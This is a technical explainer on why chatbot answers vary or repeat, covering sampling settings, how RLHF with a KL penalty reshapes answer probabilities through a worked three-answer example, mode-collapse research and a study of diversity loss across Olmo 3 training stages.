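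OpenAI's reference page, which covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, still lists a temperature setting from 0 to 2, along with top-p. But OpenAI warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so developers can't assume that the model they plan to use accepts a temperature.

The same page describes two ways to see how varied a model's replies might be. A single request can return up to 128 replies to the same message. It can also return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which would reveal a near-tie like the one in the Feynman test. These options, too, may not work with every model.

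Anthropic and Google now advise developers to use written instructions instead of sampling settings. Google Cloud suggests giving the model explicit rules for the task to make its output as predictable as possible. For instance, a program that sorts complaints could require the model to reply with one of three labels. This leaves far fewer acceptable replies, but the software still draws tokens at random, so a borderline complaint may get a different label next time.

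Reasoning adds another source of variation that developers can't always remove. They can't turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2, although they can choose among five levels of effort. Lower effort generally means less reasoning, but it isn't a substitute for temperature 0.

When a program needs exactly the same text twice, the dependable solution is to save the first reply and use it again.

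## How a reward model reshapes the odds: three answers worked through

Preference training changes a model's probabilities, while temperature, rounding and seeds act on the probabilities it already has. The change is sometimes so large that a user who regenerates a reply ten times gets the same one every time. Its size depends on the scores a reward model gives to answers and on a penalty for moving away from the original model. With only three possible answers, the result is easy to work out on a calculator.

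### Learning scores from pairs of answers

Preference training with a reward model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To get the comparisons it needs, developers commonly have a model answer the same prompt twice and ask a rater which answer is better. The model also answers the same prompt again when a user presses the regenerate button. These comparisons depend on random sampling, because raters would have nothing to compare if the model gave identical answers every time.

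As Lambert describes it, the reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to analyse paired comparisons, converts two such scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

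Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If they are equal, the probability that the rater chooses A is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 2 it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the answer that was 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13, but if the rater chose the other one, it is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

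It helps if the pairs come from the model that developers are about to tune, though they don't have to. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on pairs sampled from the model they were going to tune and another on pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard collection. On new pairs from the model to be tuned, the first reward model ranked 66% correctly and the second 59%. On UltraFeedback pairs, the first ranked 63% correctly and the second 76%.

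### Why the reward model is not the source of the variation

Regenerated answers differ because each one is sampled from the tuned model's probabilities. The reward model influenced those probabilities during training, but it normally isn't running when someone regenerates a response. A finished reward model also gives a particular prompt and answer the same score every time, apart from rounding.

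In best-of-n sampling, the software draws several answers, has a reward model score them, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey kitten, and the model answers "Smokey" with probability 0.5, "Misty" with 0.3 and "Gravel" with 0.2. The reward model scores these names 1.1, 1.0 and 0.5. If the software draws four answers, the user sees Smokey about 94% of the time, because the probability that none of the four is Smokey is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The user sees Misty about 6% of the time and Gravel about 0.2%.

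A user who regenerates under this system keeps getting Smokey, even though the language model hasn't changed. Smokey would win just as often with a score of 100, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores.

### The reward and the penalty

RLHF proper changes the language model, and there the size of the lead matters a great deal. The tuned model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over whole answers to a given prompt. The model before reward training is the reference model. Training tries to maximise

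$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's and $R(y)$ is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a rough guide to what people want, and because the reference model already writes fluent text.

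In the kitten-name example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the unchanged reference model earns an average reward of 0.95 with no penalty. A model that always answered Smokey would earn 1.1, but subtracting its KL divergence of 0.69 multiplied by $\beta$ would leave a total of 1.031. The highest possible total is 1.051, which comes from giving Smokey 82% and Misty nearly all the rest, for an average reward of 1.081 and a penalty of 0.031.

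Finding this best mixture takes only a little algebra, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) set out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

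$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So the objective is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

With a penalty, RLHF amounts to matching a particular distribution, although it is usually described as maximizing a score. Korbak (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that matching a distribution is the better description. The reference probability acts like a prior belief about how to answer, and the exponential of the reward acts like evidence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that tunes the language model on the comparisons without training a separate reward model, fits a policy of the same form.

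### The three answers

At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponentials for Smokey, Misty and Gravel are $e^{11}$, $e^{10}$ and $e^5$, or about 59,874, 22,026 and 148. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 29,937, 6,608 and 30. Dividing by their total, 36,575, gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.001. The same steps with other values of $\beta$ produce the rest of the table.

| | Smokey (reward 1.1) | Misty (reward 1.0) | Gravel (reward 0.5) | Chance that two draws agree |
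| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 0.9999 |

Raters liked Gravel least, so it fades first, as the developers wanted. But they liked Misty almost as much as Smokey. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Smokey's lead of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters would choose it over Misty. At $\beta = 1$, tuning multiplies the odds of Smokey against Misty by about 1.105, which equals the raters' odds. At $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by the tenth power of that number, about 2.7. At $\beta = 0.01$ it multiplies them by the hundredth power, about 22,000, which makes the chatbot almost certain to choose Smokey over Misty.

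The formula divides each reward by $\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

The policy is still random in every row. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true if collapse means that an answer has become impossible, but researchers who worry about mode collapse usually mean that nearly all the probability has gone to a few answers when others are about as good. A penalty as small as $\beta = 0.01$ permits that, since a user would have to regenerate about 37,000 times, on average, to see Misty once.

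### A target with little variety

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think the loss of variety after reinforcement learning comes from the problem developers pose, not from a fault in the training process. With the settings developers commonly use, the best possible solution to that problem often has little variety, and more data or computing power would only bring the model closer to it.

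Their argument rests on the ratio between two answers, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\beta}$$

If two answers start out equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities after tuning depends only on the reward gap and grows exponentially with it. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used $\beta$. At that value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

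If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the ratio stays the same as before training. This often happens in training on mathematics and programming, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. If Smokey and Misty had both earned 1 and Gravel 0, their probabilities at the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ would be 0.625, 0.375 and almost 0. The odds between the two good names would still be 5 to 3, whatever the value of $\beta$. Likewise, if a model was 15 times as likely to use one correct method as another before training, the optimum keeps that ratio, even if the developers want it to use both.

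*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that large imbalances are common because the probability of an answer tends to shrink exponentially with length. The paper warns that if a reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1, RLHF could discard a minority's preferences altogether, which it calls preference collapse. A majority's preference can also be outweighed. If 60% of raters prefer the rarer answer, the optimum gives that answer a probability of only 1.5% at $\beta = 1$, rising to 37% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.05$.

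In this example the two answers are equally likely only when $\beta$ is about 0.088. When one answer has the higher reward and the other has the higher reference probability, $\beta$ mainly determines which is more likely, and the two are about equally likely only in a narrow range of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a small artificial problem where they could calculate in advance the value of $\beta$ at which the answers would be equally likely. They calculated 0.132, and the more likely answer changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

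Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by swapping the two distributions inside the KL term. This version, the forward KL, has a reputation for spreading probability more widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it has a different optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the kitten names it gives 0.79, 0.18 and 0.03 at $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.97, 0.03 and 0.003 at $\beta = 0.01$. Probability shifts less than with the usual penalty, but Smokey still gets nearly all of it when $\beta$ is small. Names with equal rewards also keep their old ratio, as they do with the usual penalty.

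### What happened in training

To see whether a real language model behaves this way, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write either "1" or "2". Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually "1", which it had favoured before this training.

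The collapse is greater than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio of the two numbers' probabilities, so the model should still have produced both numbers unless that ratio was already extreme. A ratio that favoured 1 also can't explain any run that settled on 2.

A test on ordinary chat prompts showed much less change. Training Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, raised its average reward from 10.9 to 14.8. A measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while diversity in wording rose. The average number of functionally different answers went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error. The optimum is where training would end if it ran perfectly and for long enough, but a real run can stop far short of it.

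### Popular answers get larger updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how the probabilities move during training instead of where they end. They blame the practice of maximising average reward, with or without a penalty. Because the average weights each reward by the answer's current probability, the training signal for an answer carries the same weight. In a simplified model where each answer $i$ has its own adjustable score, the odds between two answers change at the rate

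$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$, its advantage, is its reward minus the current average. An answer that is both common and better than average gets a large push. The push makes it more common, and the next one is larger.

Sinha and colleagues say that this happens even when rewards are equal and that collapse is inevitable, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. If two answers tie and a third is worse, the more common of the two does pull ahead, but this effect weakens as the worse answer disappears.

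With rewards of 1 for Smokey and Misty and 0 for Gravel, solving the equation from the original probabilities gives Smokey 0.78 and Misty 0.21 when Gravel has fallen to 0.01. When Gravel reaches 0.001, Smokey is at 0.90 and Misty at 0.10. The odds between these two equally good names have then risen from 5:3 to more than 9:1, and they keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly.

GX-Chen's optimum would have left those odds at 5 to 3. The difference comes from the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective is expected reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective. Once Smokey exceeds its share in the reference model, the penalty counts against it, and with enough exact training the odds would return to 5 to 3. But with $\beta$ at 0.001, the pull back from 9 to 1 is equivalent to less than 0.002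 of reward. Random variation in which answers the model samples could easily outweigh that, and training may end long before the odds recover.

Under each theory, collapse can happen without any failure to explore, and a weak penalty does little to stop it. The theories disagree about tied answers, where GX-Chen and colleagues describe the final result of training and Sinha and colleagues describe the process leading to it. The test with 1 and 2 looks more like the process Sinha and colleagues describe. A small lead, perhaps from a lucky run of samples, could grow until one number had taken over, which would explain a run that settled on the less likely number.

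Sinha and colleagues also built a grid puzzle with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Early in training with GRPO, attempts reached both end points, but by the end nearly all reached the one with more paths. Something similar may happen in text, where a conclusion that a model can word in many ways has more chances to earn reward than one with few natural phrasings.

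The best evidence that weighting by probability matters comes from an experiment that removed it. Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by the frequency of the answer that earned it and left the rest of GRPO unchanged. On a task with many valid causal diagrams, the trained model produced 44% of the valid diagrams, compared with 16% without the change. Both versions included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

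### Raters prefer familiar text

Neither theory needs the raters to be biased, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they are, and that this bias would narrow the answers even if the reward model and the training were perfect. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. If raters have the same preference when they compare answers, typical answers will get higher scores than their quality deserves.

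Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the logarithm of an answer's probability under a base model. Leaving out a noise term, their reward is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum turns the extra term into another power of the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

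Suppose the three names are equally good and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling them gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so Smokey becomes more likely only because it was already the most common. A temperature below 1 also raises probabilities to a power above 1, but here the power applies to whole answers and takes effect in training, where the user can't undo it.

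Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

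The bias may be smaller than those numbers suggest, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more useful than a muddled one, so some of the measured $\alpha$ could be good judgement. The 0.57 also can't go straight into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using it anyway, with $\beta$ at 0.1, would give an exponent of 6.7 and raise Smokey to 97%. The estimate also depends on the scale of the ratings. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero, but much weaker evidence of how far it narrows a particular chatbot's answers.

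GX-Chen's ratio stays fixed when the rewards are equal, but if raters favour familiar text even slightly, equally good answers get unequal rewards and the ratio shifts further towards the common one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that more comparisons wouldn't remove either effect, because a larger sample of biased judgements only measures the bias more precisely. They found that imitation training has no such built-in direction and can leave answers either too alike or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

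### Varied answers and varied rewards

Training depends on how much the rewards differ, not how much the answers themselves differ. Three stories with different plots could all score 1.0, while two nearly identical sentences could get very different scores if only one is true. Reward variance measures only the spread of the scores. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn answers.

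For the kitten names, the variance of the reward scores is 0.053 under the reference model. If every name scored 1.0, that variance would be zero, although the names themselves would vary as much as before. The model would then learn nothing from the rewards, because reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores above the average of the model's current answers, and no name would score above that average.

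Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. If a reward model scored Smokey 1.002, Misty 1.001 and Gravel 1.000, it would rank them correctly, but the language model would learn very little from it.

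They tested this by tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with an existing reward model standing in for human judgement. One of the reward models they used for tuning was a copy of that one with its scores squeezed closer together. It ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11, and it improved the language model much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Across all the reward models used for tuning, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the reward used for training was 0.98 after one pass through the data.

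A reward model needs to be accurate as well as spread its scores out. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted real improvement, and long training with an inaccurate reward model could eventually make the answers worse even as their scores kept rising.

Tuning also reduces the differences in reward that drive it. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, the variance of the kitten rewards is down to 0.002, because nearly every draw is Smokey or Misty and their scores are close. The training signal therefore weakens as the answers become more alike, which may be one reason why real models stop short of the extreme optimum.

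### A different reward model makes a different chatbot

Two companies could tune the same language model with different reward models and end up with chatbots whose most likely answers to the same question differ. Razin and colleagues tuned several language models with each of four public reward models and found that no single reward model was best for every language model.

Training twice on the same comparisons can produce different reward models. Training starts from partly random values and takes the examples in a random order, so a different random seed can shift the scores slightly. The exponential then magnifies the shift. Suppose a second training run scored Smokey at 1.0 and Misty at 1.1, the reverse of the first. At $\beta = 0.1$, Smokey's share would be 0.38 instead of 0.82, and Misty would be the most likely answer at 0.62.

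The company made those random choices once, before release, so regenerating an answer normally draws again from the same tuned model. If the company later tunes an updated version with a different reward model, a user who had been getting Smokey for months might start getting Misty.

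## Olmo 3: where in training the answers become alike

If the formula for the optimal policy is a good guide, RLHF should make a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, to imitate human-written summaries. They then tuned the result with RLHF, using a KL penalty with β at 0.05 and a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

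After RLHF, the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each. The RLHF summaries were again more alike, but only slightly, which suggests that the model had drifted towards one style whatever the post was about. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't explain this effect.

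Other results fit the formula less well. In these runs, a stronger KL penalty made the summaries of a post more alike, and worse, although it should preserve variety by holding the tuned model closer to the reference model. Among models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between imitation and RLHF. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on long answers.

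The comparison was also between RLHF and imitation training, rather than between RLHF and the base model, so it couldn't show how much variety imitation training had already removed. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the steps separately and found that imitation and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the spread of finished outputs.

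### Thirteen versions of one model

In April 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss from the base model onwards. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. All 13 copies in the study have 7 billion parameters. One is the base model itself, and the other 12 descend from it by one of three routes:

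- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the imitation stage it learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training on about 200,000 pairs of answers and a round of reinforcement learning followed.
- Instruct answers directly. It began as a copy of Think taken after the imitation stage, then imitated another 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through the same two later stages, with about 260,000 pairs.
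- RL-Zero, which comes in six versions, skips imitation and preference training and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The preference stage uses DPO, which has no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning stage for Think and Instruct has no KL penalty and bases its rewards on things software can check, such as whether a sum is right. So neither model went through RLHF as Kirk and colleagues practised it.

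Karouzos and colleagues gave each copy 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics, story writing and answering questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. Each copy answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers.

### Measuring how far apart the answers are

The main measure is semantic distance. A separate model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, as for unrelated texts. The score is the average distance over all 120 pairs that can be formed from sixteen answers.

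The Vendi score turns the same comparisons into an effective number of distinct answers:

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. If the answers fall into groups, identical within a group and unrelated between groups, each non-zero $\lambda_i$ is one group's share of the answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and two groups of eight score 2. With twelve answers of one kind and four of another, the score is about 1.75 and the average semantic distance is 0.4, because 48 of the 120 pairs differ.

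Real answers seldom form such clean groups, so the score is not a literal count of groups. If 16 answers were all at a distance of 0.12 from each other, the Vendi score would be about 1.9, even though the answers would not form two groups.

Two further measures cover wording and logic. The wording measure counts the different runs of one to five tokens in the 16 answers and adjusts for length. The logic measure uses a model to check whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the score is above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

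### Two routes to a similar end

Averaged over the 15 tasks, semantic distance was 0.32 in the base model, 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The table shows the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
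| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of six | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened while it was being trained to imitate other models. Instruct's imitation stage appears gentler, but it started from the copy of Think that had already lost 62% of its variety. This second round of imitation, with examples from more sources, restored some variety, and preference training then removed most of what Instruct had regained.

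These averages combine very different results from different tasks. Think's loss of variety at the imitation stage ranged from 45% on instructions with checkable requirements to 80% on very short news summaries. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, preference training increased the variety of Instruct's answers by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37% of that level.

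Sampling settings don't explain the gap. The base model's average distance was 0.37 at the temperature its developers recommend, 1.0, only a little above the 0.32 in the main comparison.

The RL-Zero models kept most of the variety (93%), but they also improved much less. On GSM8K, between 50% and 61% of their first answers were right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, picked their stories over the base model's only about half the time. One longer run on programming is a partial exception. It raised first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 1.6% to 66.5% without reducing the overall distance between answers, though its correct programs were closer together than the base model's.

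### Reasoning switched off

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning itself makes the answers more alike, by running the Think models with an empty reasoning section. On GSM8K, semantic distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. They concluded that training had built the sameness into the model, and that switching off the reasoning doesn't restore variety.

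Their figures for summaries don't support such a general conclusion. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summaries of news articles also became more varied. But the quality fell. The judge preferred Think's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it, so much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries.

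### More words for the same thing

Wording often became more varied even as the answers became more alike in meaning. On story prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Someone who regenerated a story could therefore get much the same story each time in different sentences.

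This pattern held on 10 of the 15 tasks. On the other five (GSM8K, algebra, two programming sets and the very short news summaries), the wording also became less varied. Some of the rise on the 10 tasks may reflect the base model repeating itself, because repetition within a single answer also lowers the wording score, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures.

Semantic distance can also miss differences. The finished models' stories still scored slightly above 1 on the contradiction measure, so they tended to disagree about what happened even though they were close in semantic distance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories' emotional arcs and openings became more uniform even under training methods meant to preserve diversity. Stories can score well for varied wording or semantic distance and still be repetitive in these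 ways.

### Is RLHF to blame?

In Think, most of the narrowing happened before training on preference comparisons began, although people often attribute the sameness of chatbot answers to RLHF. The same preference method then removed 4% of the variety in Think and 23% in the other version, apparently because Think had little left to lose. How much variety a stage removes therefore depends on what the earlier stages did and on the examples they used.

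This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF with a reward model narrowed summaries further after imitation, because Olmo has no such stage to compare. The reasons a reward objective concentrates probability still apply. But Olmo shows that a model can lose most of its variety through imitation alone, so the difference in variety between a base model and a finished chatbot doesn't measure what RLHF did.

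Karouzos and colleagues believe Think narrowed so sharply because its examples came from only two teachers, and they advise developers to use more. That is plausible, but Think and Instruct differ in other ways too. Instruct's examples contained no written reasoning and included different kinds of task, and Instruct had already been through Think's imitation stage. A cleaner test would use the same prompts and change only the number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data to future work.

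The teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had been through reinforcement learning before they generated the examples used to train Think. If reinforcement learning had narrowed their answers, Think would have picked up the narrowness by imitating them. The loss of variety seen at Olmo's imitation stage could therefore have begun in the teacher models' reinforcement learning.

### How much of the loss is worth having

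Training can reduce variety just by removing mistakes, as when a model that gave five different answers to a sum learns to give the right one every time. To separate this harmless loss from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. The distance between correct answers would stay the same if training had only removed mistakes, so a fall means that the correct answers have also become more alike.

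The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in spread among correct answers by the fall among all answers, to estimate roughly how much of the overall fall is real narrowing.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share that is real narrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
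| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work. On IFEval, where a prompt might set a word limit but leave the rest open, training removed most of the variety among answers that met the requirements. The share for MBPP is 38% in the study's text, but the distances it reports give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think.

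The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. It counts only problems with at least two correct answers, and the base model rarely wrote a working program, so its score comes from a small and probably easy part of the test. In mathematics, the correct answers to a problem all end with the same result but differ in how they get there. That variety is useful if someone wants to compare several attempts.

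Stories and questions about values have no correct answers to check against, so this split can't be made for them. The judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, a large gain in quality. But it compared only one story from each model at a time, so its choices couldn't reflect the resemblance among all 16 of a model's stories.

On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, the finished Think and Instruct models both kept only 22% of the base model's semantic distance between answers. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

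Some of the loss seems avoidable. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored selected layers of tuned models and recovered variety while keeping answer quality high, so better answers do not always require less variety.

### Too alike or too varied

A base model can produce a good deal of nonsense, so a model with less variety than a base model doesn't necessarily have too little. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues instead used people as the standard, comparing the chance that two of a model's answers agree with the chance that two people's answers agree. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, two people's answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.82. Dividing the model's probability by the people's gives a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the model is too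 narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

Four small chat models answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the models were too narrow on every survey, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a ratio close to 1.

Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models to imitate the real respondents. A little training made Qwen3.5-2B worse, raising its ratio on one American survey from 0.99 to 2.22. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

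Random error helps to explain why training on a small set of examples can make a model's answers less varied. Suppose the true split between two answers is 60/40, and half of all training runs learn 80/20 while the other half learn 40/60. The runs are right on average, but two answers from the same run match with probability 0.68 in the first half and 0.52 in the second. The average is 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the true split. Error can also make a model slightly too varied, since a model that hasn't yet learned which answer is more popular might split 50/50.

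Before training on human solutions, two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more than people's accepted solutions did, and two Gemma models, from Google, wrote programs that varied less. The typical ratios of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and the training moved all four models towards 1. Some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs may have come from mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human solutions had passed the tests.

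Imitation brought these models closer to human variety because they were copying many people, whereas Olmo 3 Think copied two models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, also traces much of the narrowing in imitation training to examples with little variety, and reports that the narrowing gets worse as models get larger. Every Olmo model in the study had 7 billion parameters, so much larger chatbots trained in a similar way could lose even more variety.

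## Naming a random city: why new answers often repeat old ones

When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, the vast majority of its answers were "Valparaíso, Chile". They used the default temperature and reasoning level, and got much the same result with and without a user's chat history.

If a model drew evenly from 1,000 cities, two answers would match about once in 1,000 attempts. If it named one city 80% of the time, they would match at least 64% of the time. Including the word "random" in the message changes the model's input but not how the software draws an answer. Valparaíso may be a favourite because it looks like a random choice in a way that London or Paris doesn't, even though giving the same answer nearly every time isn't random.

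Games of chance show the same problem. *SimpleStrat*, a conference presentation on making answers more varied, opens with an example of rock-paper-scissors in which the model chose rock 99 times out of 100, so an opponent who noticed could win nearly every round by playing paper.

Repetition was already obvious in early versions of ChatGPT. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from it, and more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. They concluded that the jokes weren't hard-coded, but that the model hadn't invented most of them either.

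### Counting answers that are really different

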